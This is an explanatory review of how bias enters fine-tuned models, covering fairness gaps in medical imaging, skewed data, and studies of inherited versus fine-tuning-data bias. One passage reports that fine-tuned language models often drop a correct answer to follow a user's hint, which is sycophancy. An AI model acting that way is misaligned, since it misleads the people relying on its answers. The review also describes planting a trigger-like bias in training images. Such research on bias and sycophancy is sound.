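# Bias from skewed fine-tuning of pre-trained models: how it is inherited, amplified, measured and exploited

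## Fine-tuning, skewed data and what is meant by bias

Most AI systems that read medical scans or clinical notes start as more general models. A developer takes a pre-trained model, which someone has already trained on a large general dataset for others to adapt, and trains it further on a smaller dataset for one job, such as finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. This further training is called fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, called pre-training followed by fine-tuning the current paradigm in machine learning. Developers of medical language models also mostly fine-tune an existing general-purpose model, using medical questions and answers, according to *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025).

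A fine-tuned model can work better for some patients than for others. For example, it may miss disease more often in women than in men, or raise false alarms more often for Black patients than for White patients. Researchers call such a difference bias, and they disagree about its source. It could come from the pre-trained model, from the fine-tuning data, or from a training process that turns a small imbalance in the data into a larger one. Someone with access to the training data can also introduce it deliberately.

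### Three ways to fine-tune

Pre-training takes a lot of data but few labels. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and in medicine each one takes up a clinician's time. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers avoid much of this work by training the model on huge collections of unlabelled images, using exercises that need no human answers, such as reconstructing a hidden part of a picture. A large model trained this way and offered as the starting point for many tasks is called a foundation model. The labelled data are used in fine-tuning and may cover only a few hundred patients.

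Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers (often many millions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are arranged in layers. Roughly, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each disease. The developer decides how many of the weights fine-tuning can change.

Frozen-feature fine-tuning trains only a new last layer. Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, condenses each image into 768 features. In the simplest set-up that Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested, the score for a disease is a weighted sum,

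score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇₆₈f₇₆₈ + b,

and fine-tuning chooses the w's and b while the f's stay as they were. If pre-training left out some detail that matters for one group of patients, no choice of w's will bring it back.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so it can overwrite far more of what the model learned in pre-training. *AdaptAD* (2026), a study of staging Alzheimer's disease, lists its drawbacks: heavy computation, a separate copy of the whole model for each task and, with only a few hundred patients, a risk of overfitting, where the model memorises its training cases and does badly on new ones. Gupta and colleagues add "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of general abilities gained in pre-training.

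Adapters are a compromise in which the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In the best-known method, LoRA, the added weights form a correction to a layer's existing weights. Suppose a layer holds a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. LoRA learns two thin tables, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), and the layer then computes with W + BA. LoRA therefore trains 16,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train a million. The developer can add BA to W before the model goes into use, so, as *Deep Reprogramming Distillation for Medical Foundation Models* (2026) points out, LoRA does not slow the finished model down. Other adapters are small new modules placed inside the frozen model; the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) puts their usual size at 0.5–8% of the full model.

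None of the three is best in general. A later review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), found no consistent relationship between the number of weights a developer updates and how well the model performs. The effect on fairness looks no more predictable. When Gupta and colleagues put a larger trainable module on top of Rad-DINO, accuracy rose on all eight labels they tested, but the differences between patient groups shrank for some diseases and grew for others. The choice still matters when comparing studies of bias, since two studies may disagree only because one freezes the features and the other retrains everything. Wang and Russakovsky, who let all the layers change, describe their results as an upper bound on the effect fine-tuning can have.

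### Error rates and fairness gaps

A diagnostic model usually gives each patient a score, and the hospital sets a threshold above which the score counts as a positive result. At a given threshold, the true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags as positive. The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it flags as positive.

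Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients who have pneumonia, 900 men and 100 women. It detects 90% of the cases in men (810) and 70% of the cases in women (70), so its overall sensitivity is 88% (880 of 1,000). The overall sensitivity does not show the difference between the sexes. The false negative rate is 10% for men and 30% for women, so a woman with pneumonia is three times as likely as a man to go undetected. Underdiagnosis is a higher rate of missed disease in one subgroup (patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age band or race, or a combination of these).

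Overall sensitivity can even rise while the gap between men and women widens. If a developer adjusted this model so that it found 92% of cases in men and only 60% in women, overall sensitivity would rise to 88.8%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* defines performance-affecting bias as any difference in a performance measure Q between groups A and B, or |Q(A) − Q(B)| > 0. With more than two groups, the common summary is the fairness gap, which is the value for the best-served subgroup minus the value for the worst-served one. In the pneumonia example, the fairness gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points. A small gap does not prove that a model is good, since a model that misses half the cases in every group has no gap. Similarly, *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that several models that write chest X-ray reports had small gaps but produced poor reports.

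The meaning of "positive" also depends on the label a model predicts. Some X-ray models predict the label "no finding", so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model has called healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* therefore measures underdiagnosis by the false positive rate rather than the false negative rate.

All of these rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it means the model catches more pneumonia but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

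A model can have equal AUCs across groups but unequal error rates. The pneumonia model could rank women as accurately as it ranks men but score each woman 0.1 lower than a comparable man. The AUC within each sex would be the same, but at a shared threshold the model would miss a larger share of sick women than of sick men. A lower threshold for women would close the gap without retraining.

It seems to be common for a model to rank patients about equally well in each group but have different false positive rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models built by frozen-feature fine-tuning. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model showed a significant racial difference in AUC, but the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.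 The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The evidence for equal AUC is weaker, because some racial groups were small. At the first hospital, the test could typically detect a difference in AUC only if it exceeded about 0.08.

### Three kinds of skew

Skewed data are training data in which groups are unevenly represented, unevenly labelled, or tied to an outcome by accident.

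Uneven representation is the easiest kind of skew to picture. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) uses eye images in which 90.3% of patients are non-Hispanic and 4.3% are Hispanic. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so non-Hispanic patients as a group carry about 21 times as much weight as Hispanic patients. A change to the model can therefore lower the average error by helping non-Hispanic patients slightly, even if it hurts Hispanic patients badly.

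A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not in general. The standard medical example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a plastic tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so a model can score well by finding the tube. That is useless in practice because the patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a model reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

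The size of the effect varies. Pedersen and colleagues trained a last layer on the frozen features of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained largely on chest X-rays, and got a difference of only 0.028. They also checked five images by eye and found drains that the dataset's labels had missed in three of them, which could have made the comparison less accurate. Such a shortcut becomes a fairness problem when it is more common in one group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of the gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection to drains. When drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

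Labels can also be wrong more often for one group. Developers who train a model to predict a condition such as serious infection often give a negative label to any patient who never had the test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age, sex, complaint and urgency score. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of the White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. A few more infections in Black patients could therefore enter the data as "no infection", and a model trained on that data would underestimate their risk. The difference is small, and it was reversed for the troponin test, which looks for heart damage and which Black patients were more likely to get. Chang and colleagues did not train a model, so the harm to patients is an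 inference from the testing rates.

Mislabelling some of a group's data can do more harm than leaving the group out of training altogether. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, skewed a set of chest X-rays in controlled steps and tested each model on unaltered data. With the original training data, the sensitivity gap between men and women was 0.01. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.06. Keeping the women but relabelling a fifth of their positive cases as negative raised it to 0.09, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.48. The result may not hold for a group whose disease looks different on the image, because what a model learns from other groups would then apply less well to that group.

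### Inherited, learned and amplified bias

The same gap can have different origins. Suppose pneumonia appears in 10% of X-rays for both men and women, but the fine-tuning labels record it in 10% of men and 8% of women. A model that flags pneumonia at those labelled rates has learned the bias of its fine-tuning data, while one that flags 10% of men and 5% of women shows amplified bias, meaning its output is more biased than the data. Researchers have several formulas for the excess. Now suppose the labels are correct and the sexes are equally represented, but the model still flags too few women, and the same fine-tuning does not produce this result with a different pre-trained model. The bias is then called inherited, because the pre-trained model already had it.

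Inherited, persistent and amplified bias have all been found in medical imaging. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six pre-trained models without fine-tuning them, and five did better on pneumothorax images with drains than on those without. Anyone who fine-tunes one of those five starts with a model that already has the shortcut. Fine-tuning may not remove the effects of skewed pre-training. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), models pre-trained on artificial scans with the skewed patient mix of the real data did worse, after fine-tuning on real scans, than models pre-trained on a balanced mix, however many real scans the fine-tuning used. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*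 (2025) reports amplification, as training on biased labels widened an age gap even with equal numbers of younger and older patients.

Bias can also come from a combination of the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning dataset. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examines software that judges whether Bengali text is positive or negative. It describes two pre-trained models fine-tuned on the same dataset, one of which then favoured Indian identities and the other Bangladeshi ones. Changing the dataset could also reverse the direction of bias in a single pre-trained model.

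Researchers disagree about which source of bias matters most. Some think it is the pre-trained model, because fine-tuning builds on its features and can leave their flaws in place. Others think it is the fine-tuning data, because training on the new task overwrites most of what the model learned before. A third group thinks it is the training process, because it can produce a larger bias than any in the data.

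Who has to fix the problem depends on where the bias comes from. If it is mostly inherited, the few organisations that build foundation models have to fix it, and a hospital that downloads one can do little except choose another. Queiroz and colleagues note that the cost of building such models shuts out much of the world, including Africa, according to people working there. If the bias comes mostly from the fine-tuning data, the hospital or company that assembles the data can address it directly. Wang and Russakovsky favour intervening at this stage, because the dataset is far smaller and the people collecting it know what harm to look for, but also want the makers of pre-trained models to document their data and known biases. If training amplifies bias, balanced data will not be enough, and whoever runs the training has to change the method or correct the model's output. Ceccon and colleagues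 observe that recent regulation requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias and reduce it, but does not specify how.

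## The view that bias is inherited from the pre-trained model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in response to particular examples, so anything from pre-training that those examples don't affect, including bias, may survive. A hospital could therefore fine-tune a model on a perfectly balanced dataset and still end up with a biased one. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument with a short piece of algebra in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and then tested it on image models.

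### The linear argument

The algebra concerns a classifier that scores an input x with a weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function σ. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. Salman and colleagues call the model biased towards a feature if that feature changes the score a lot.

For each fine-tuning example, the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, is

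(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where y is the correct answer, 0 or 1. The part in brackets is a single number, the amount by which the model's probability overshoots the answer. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Every update is therefore a scaled copy of the input x, and a weight whose input is 0 doesn't move.

For example, a pre-trained model might have weights w = (1, 2), where the second input records something that never occurs in the fine-tuning data and so is always 0. The first example is x = (1, 0) with correct answer 0. The score is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the gradient is 0.73 × (1, 0) = (0.73, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the weights become (0.63, 2). Later examples also change only the first weight, so the second is still 2 after a million examples.

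Suppose the first weight ends up at −1. The model gives the input (1, 0) a probability of 0.27, which is on the correct side of 0.5. But if the model is later used on an input with the second feature, such as (1, 1), the score is −1 + 2 = 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. The answer flips because of a feature that the fine-tuning data never contained, and a test set drawn from the same source would not reveal the problem.

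The argument also covers combinations of features. If two inputs are always equal in the fine-tuning data, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its pre-trained value. In general, n examples can change the weights in at most n independent directions, so a linear model with 10,000 inputs and 300 fine-tuning patients keeps its pre-trained values in at least 9,700 independent directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) shows that, in linear regression without noise, a model trained until it fits the fine-tuning data exactly has the new task's correct weights in the directions those data cover and the pre-trained weights in all the others.

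### Where the argument weakens

Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. If each step multiplies the second weight by 0.999, it falls from 2 to about 0.74 after 1,000 steps. The effect depends on the settings and on how long fine-tuning lasts. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of cats and dogs for about 100 steps, and their settings imply that decay shrank the weights by less than 0.1%.

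The bigger difficulty is that real models have many layers, and full fine-tuning changes them all. The example model can be split into a first layer with weights (1, 2), which produces one feature, and a last layer that multiplies that feature by 1, so the overall weights are still (1, 2). Fine-tuning on inputs whose second coordinate is 0 still doesn't change the 2 in the first layer, but it can now change the last layer.

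Suppose the new task needs an overall first weight of 4. If the steps are small, training raises both the first-layer weight and the last-layer weight from 1 to 2 to reach it. The overall weights are then (2 × 2, 2 × 2) = (4, 4). The model's sensitivity to the second feature has doubled, although no fine-tuning example contained that feature. If the new task had needed an overall first weight of 0.25, the same process would have halved the sensitivity.

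Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that when a two-layer linear model is fine-tuned, the first layer's response to directions absent from the fine-tuning data stays fixed while the last layer changes. Shachaf and colleagues have a similar result for linear networks of any depth, given a particular kind of starting point. In their result, the inherited part keeps its direction and training rescales it. So in these models the inherited bias survives, though its size may change.

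The guarantee does not hold for real networks, because they are not linear. A yellow square in a photograph activates edge and colour detectors that ordinary photographs also activate, so fine-tuning on pictures without the square can still change the weights that the response to it depends on. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that full fine-tuning distorted the pre-trained features of a small non-linear network from the start. The linear result does seem to hold in part, since Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of real image models changed the features of familiar kinds of image more than those of unfamiliar ones. The algebra shows that bias can survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it survives in a deep network.

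### Planted and natural biases in image models

Salman and colleagues began by planting a bias in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the pictures in its 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged, so a model trained on the pictures could learn to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the model on other collections of pictures, such as birds, aircraft, food and flowers, in which the square never appeared.

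They added the square to test images that the model had classified correctly and measured the share it then got wrong. Covering part of a picture can cause mistakes by itself, so they made the same measurement on models pre-trained on the clean version of ImageNet. Under frozen-feature fine-tuning, the models with the planted bias made more of these mistakes across the new tasks. The last layer is trained from scratch, but the frozen features still respond to the square. Under full fine-tuning, the effect was smaller but still present.

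Planting the square in only a small fraction of the ImageNet pictures was enough for the bias to carry over to the fine-tuned models. Adding it to more pictures made the pre-trained model more sensitive to it, but showed no clear trend in the fine-tuned models. The strength of a bias before fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to its strength afterwards, which makes it harder to screen pre-trained models.

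They also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to the fine-tuning data at random, evenly across the classes, so that it did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning on these data removed the effect, but fine-tuning with frozen features did not fully remove it. The linear argument fits the full fine-tuning result, since the square is now in the data and training can correct the weights attached to it.

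The yellow square was artificial, so the next two experiments used things that really appear in photographs. In one, Salman and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to build a training set in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, all without people. The model remained highly sensitive to people under both kinds of fine-tuning. The 970 pictures could not have taught it that people are irrelevant, so this case is close to the two-weight example.

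The other experiment trained models to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The pre-training set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned on 10,000 new faces, using three different mixes: women only, 80% women, and equal numbers of men and women. Each mix had as many old faces as young ones within each sex. With every mix and either kind of fine-tuning, the model was more sensitive to gender than one pre-trained on a balanced set.

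The CelebA result is the strongest evidence here against a hospital relying on balanced data. The evenly mixed version included 5,000 men to correct the link between gender and age, and every weight could change, but some of the link survived. The linear argument does not predict this. It may be because gender affects many parts of a face, so a link to gender takes more training to undo than a link to a square in the corner of an image. The experiment is also unusual because the first training set was no larger than the second, whereas real pre-training sets are usually far larger than the sets used for fine-tuning.

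In all of these cases, someone had planted the bias. For their last test, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that ImageNet already had. A model trained on ImageNet is more likely to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, none of them tennis balls or fences. When they added the yellow shape or the chain pattern to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the model's predictions were concentrated in particular classes, after both frozen-feature and full fine-tuning. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 spread its predictions almost evenly across the classes.

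This is probably the best evidence in the set, because nobody planted the sensitivity and the fine-tuning data were plentiful. It shows that the fine-tuned model inherited the sensitivity from pre-training, but not that the sensitivity would harm one group of people more than another.

The main experiments all used ResNet-18, a small network even in 2022. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test on other architectures, frozen-feature fine-tuning passed the bias on each time, but under full fine-tuning every other architecture inherited less of it than ResNet-18. Newer architectures can still inherit bias, though. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an ImageNet-trained model that responded to text in the corner of chest X-rays, even after full fine-tuning.

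### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

If models inherit bias from the pre-trained model, reducing it there should help every model fine-tuned from it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* using RoBERTa, a language model that developers at the time often fine-tuned to classify text. Hate-speech detectors built on such models tend to flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim".

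Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset, with a penalty that grew the more the model's prediction changed when a group's name was deleted from a sentence. They then removed the last layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without the penalty. Their datasets included one from the social network Gab and one from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. To test whether the benefit had lasted, they ran the final detectors on 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that each mention a group.

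Share of the harmless sentences flagged as hate speech:

| First dataset → second dataset | No first round | First round without penalty | First round with penalty | No first round, penalty in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 31% | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Gab → Stormfront | 27% | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| Stormfront → Gab | 28% | 33% | 25% | 19% |

The two middle columns give the fairest comparison, because those models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the penalty. The penalty lowered false alarms in every row, although the Stormfront-to-Gab results varied enough between runs that the ranges overlap. Since the second dataset was the same each time, the improvement must have come from upstream. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be. However, the last column shows that the same penalty worked even better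 when Jin and colleagues applied it in the final round, which is a reason for caution.

The benefit did not always last. In one test, the first task was guessing people's occupations from short biographies, and the second was working out which person a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the pronoun task scored 8.0 points higher on sentences that matched gender stereotypes than on sentences that went against them. An ordinary first round of training widened that gap to 10.5 points. Adding bias reduction to the first round narrowed it to 9.3, which was still wider than with no first round. The benefit on Gab also largely disappeared when a single first round targeted bias related to both group names and African American dialect.

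Freezing the less biased layers preserved the reduction in bias when the final dataset was Gab, at the expense of some accuracy. When the final dataset was Stormfront, freezing raised the false alarm rate from 19% to 35%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple, misleading cues. Starting from a less biased model therefore does not guarantee a less biased result, even when most of its weights are unchanged.

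More recent work is consistent with their main result. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained a set of weight changes to reduce bias in pre-trained Llama and Mistral models, then applied the same changes to the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Bias fell strongly in those versions too, with only a slight loss in language ability. The same changes would probably not have worked so well if fine-tuning had rebuilt the bias in a different form.

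### Language models before and after adaptation

Another way to look for inheritance is to measure the same biases before and after a model is given a new task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, did this with four language models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two workers, such as a carpenter and a cook. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model chose that occupation for male and for female pronouns. They first let the model continue the text, then gave it a prompt that posed the task as a multiple-choice question.

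Occupations that leaned male or female before prompting leaned the same way afterwards, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate set of questions about other characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Changing the worked examples in the prompt made little difference. With up to 100 examples, many chosen to go against stereotypes, the gender correlation in the smaller Llama model stayed at 0.90 or above.

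These figures come from prompting, not fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it would be surprising if the biases had vanished. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. Earlier studies that fine-tuned language models, mostly older and smaller ones, generally found weak correlations between bias before and after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues think this may be partly because those studies used different measures at the two stages.

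A correlation also does not measure the size of a bias. If adaptation halved the gender gap for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Something like this happened in the largest Llama model, whose average gap fell from 22 to 10 percentage points with a simple prompt, while the correlation was 0.94.

One of their comparisons does involve fine-tuning. They measured the same occupational gaps in the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. Instruction tuning left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged, with correlations between the two versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. It made the average gap somewhat smaller, from 41 to 34 points in Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon.

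A more direct test is to swap the fine-tuning data between models, as Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, and two instruction datasets, and fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a pre-trained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared a fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that the biases come more from pre-training than from the fine-tuning data.

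The grouping was loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, sorting by pre-trained model scored 0.10, by dataset 0.03 and at random 0.01. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pre-training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned, so it is not limited to the researchers' own adapters.

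The largest study of this kind, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), followed the bias from the beginning of training, using more than 780 copies of language models saved at different points. It compared pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in this rate came in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language. From about the same point, the model's preferences tracked how often the words appeared together in its training text.

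Later fine-tuning changed little. Yahia and colleagues copied internal activity from pre-trained models into their fine-tuned versions, and vice versa. The copied activity produced the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own activity did. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the neurons linked to social bias in Olmo 3 barely changed position over eight stages of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still change the strength of a preference. Stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

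All this fine-tuning was the general kind that turns a language model into an assistant. The results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves social stereotypes in place, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning on a small, heavily skewed dataset, which shifts a model much more strongly in one direction.

Even if the bias starts in pre-training, removing it there may be difficult. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 recipes for the pre-training data. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved race scores up on one test and down on the other. Scores also depend on chance, as ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, though by only 4 points overall.

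Fine-tuned models do not always inherit their bias from the pre-trained model. In CLIP, a family of models that link images and text, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that bias before adaptation did not reliably predict bias afterwards, which is consistent with the counterargument that full fine-tuning overwrites what a model inherits. Other biases hardly show in a model's answers until fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change a correct answer because of a cue in the question, such as a user's hint about which answer to pick. Pre-trained models almost never did this, so testing only their answers would have revealed almost no problem, but their fine-tuned versions often did. The internal pattern behind the behaviour was already faintly present before fine-tuning, which made it three to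 five times stronger.

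## The view that the fine-tuning data decide

A language model pre-trained on general text learns a specific task, such as sorting biographies by occupation or flagging rude comments, from the fine-tuning examples. If those examples contain the same stereotypes as the pre-training text, the classifier could be biased regardless of whatever bias it inherited from pre-training, and removing bias from the pre-trained model would achieve little.

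The best-known evidence that a fine-tuned language classifier's bias comes mostly from its fine-tuning data is from Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022). In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they tested this by altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning while keeping the fine-tuning data the same.

### Altering the pre-trained model

Their first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, and each biography uses either "he" or "she". The version they used leaves out these pronouns, so a classifier can infer gender only from other words, such as "mother". For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for women by the rate for men.

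The other task was to flag the toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 50 words that refer to groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim", they compared the false positive rate for comments containing the word with the overall rate.

They also measured bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they used sentences such as "she is a nurse" and calculated

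log(p_she / q_she) − log(p_he / q_he),

where p is the probability the model gives the version with that pronoun and q is the same probability with the occupation hidden. If naming the occupation doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the score is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.4. For the toxicity task, they had the model complete sentences such as "a gay person is ..." and used a separate classifier to score how negative its 20 likeliest words were.

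They then altered RoBERTa in several ways. They started some versions from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, and in others they added random noise to the numbers that represent words. They also applied SentDebias at up to 50 times its standard strength. This method finds the directions in which a model's representations differ by gender and subtracts them.

These changes had little effect on the occupation classifier. Without any pre-training, its gaps across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of ordinary RoBERTa, although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. With SentDebias at its strongest, the correlation was 0.96. At every strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

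The toxicity results were less clear. Skipping pre-training reduced the median bias a little, and the pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.64 with the pattern in ordinary pre-trained models. The largest biases, such as the one against the term "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, whose method did help, because that method reduced bias while training the model on a related task. SentDebias changes how the model represents words but doesn't teach it to do any task differently.

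### How much each source explains

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa linked some occupations more to women, and the fine-tuned classifier tended to recognise women better in those occupations. The correlation was 0.43, and the equivalent figure for toxicity was 0.59. Steed and colleagues argue that the correlation has a common cause, since nurses, for example, are more often women in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning biographies. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) nevertheless lists them among researchers who found no such correlation.

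To separate the two, they fitted a regression that predicts the log of the true positive ratio from the bias before fine-tuning and the share of biographies in each occupation that use "she". The coefficient for the share was 0.633, so a share 10 percentage points higher goes with a ratio about 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065). The coefficient for the earlier bias was −0.018, so lowering that bias by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, goes with a change of only 0.5%. The sign is also the opposite of what inheritance would predict, because women did slightly better in occupations that the pre-trained model linked less to women.

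In unmodified RoBERTa, the earlier bias by itself explained 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%.

The evidence that the fine-tuning data decide the bias is weaker for toxicity than Steed and colleagues suggest. Across all their pre-trained versions, a 10-point rise in the share of a word's mentions that are toxic went with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a rise of 0.1, or one standard deviation, in negative sentiment before fine-tuning went with a 3.7% higher rate. In unmodified RoBERTa, however, the two figures were nearly equal, at 6.5% and 5.9%. Accounting for the fine-tuning data also barely changed the coefficient for earlier bias, from 0.569 to 0.568. The fine-tuning data therefore seem to account for the apparently inherited bias in occupations but not in toxicity.

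### When either source is enough

A regression cannot show that changing the data would change the classifier. Steed and colleagues tested this directly by removing biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. This balancing made almost no difference to pre-trained RoBERTa, and the resulting gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. They note that the share of women is only a rough proxy for bias in the data, and that removing some biographies does not change the wording of the rest.

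They then removed from the toxicity data every comment that contained any of the 50 group words. The table compares the resulting patterns of bias with the pattern in an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

| Pre-training | Comments mentioning the groups | Correlation with the ordinary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Removed | 0.93 |
| No | Kept | 0.64 |
| No | Removed | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when both sources were gone. The ordinary classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learns this association from web pages that use the word as an insult, and that the association can therefore affect the classifier even when the word never appears in the fine-tuning data. But a model without pre-training could also learn it from a few fine-tuning comments.

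This weakens the case from the earlier experiments, because if either source is enough to produce the bias, removing only one will have little effect even when that source matters. For toxicity, pre-training alone preserved more of the pattern than the fine-tuning data alone did. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the model without pre-training was only 67.4% accurate, against 94.3% for ordinary RoBERTa, and a poor classifier makes noisier errors. Still, cleaning only the fine-tuning data may work as poorly as cleaning only the pre-trained model.

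### Removing the words that reveal gender

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this experiment with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. They too found that altering the pre-trained model had little effect on the finished classifiers, that the fine-tuning data predicted the gaps better than bias in the pre-trained model did, and that equalising the numbers of men and women did not help.

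They then looked for other words that revealed gender by searching BERT's vocabulary for common words that it represented similarly to "he" or "she". They checked the list by hand and deleted the top 75 words from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, pre-trained BERT had a smaller gender gap in every occupation. Finding the words with an older set of word representations worked about as well.

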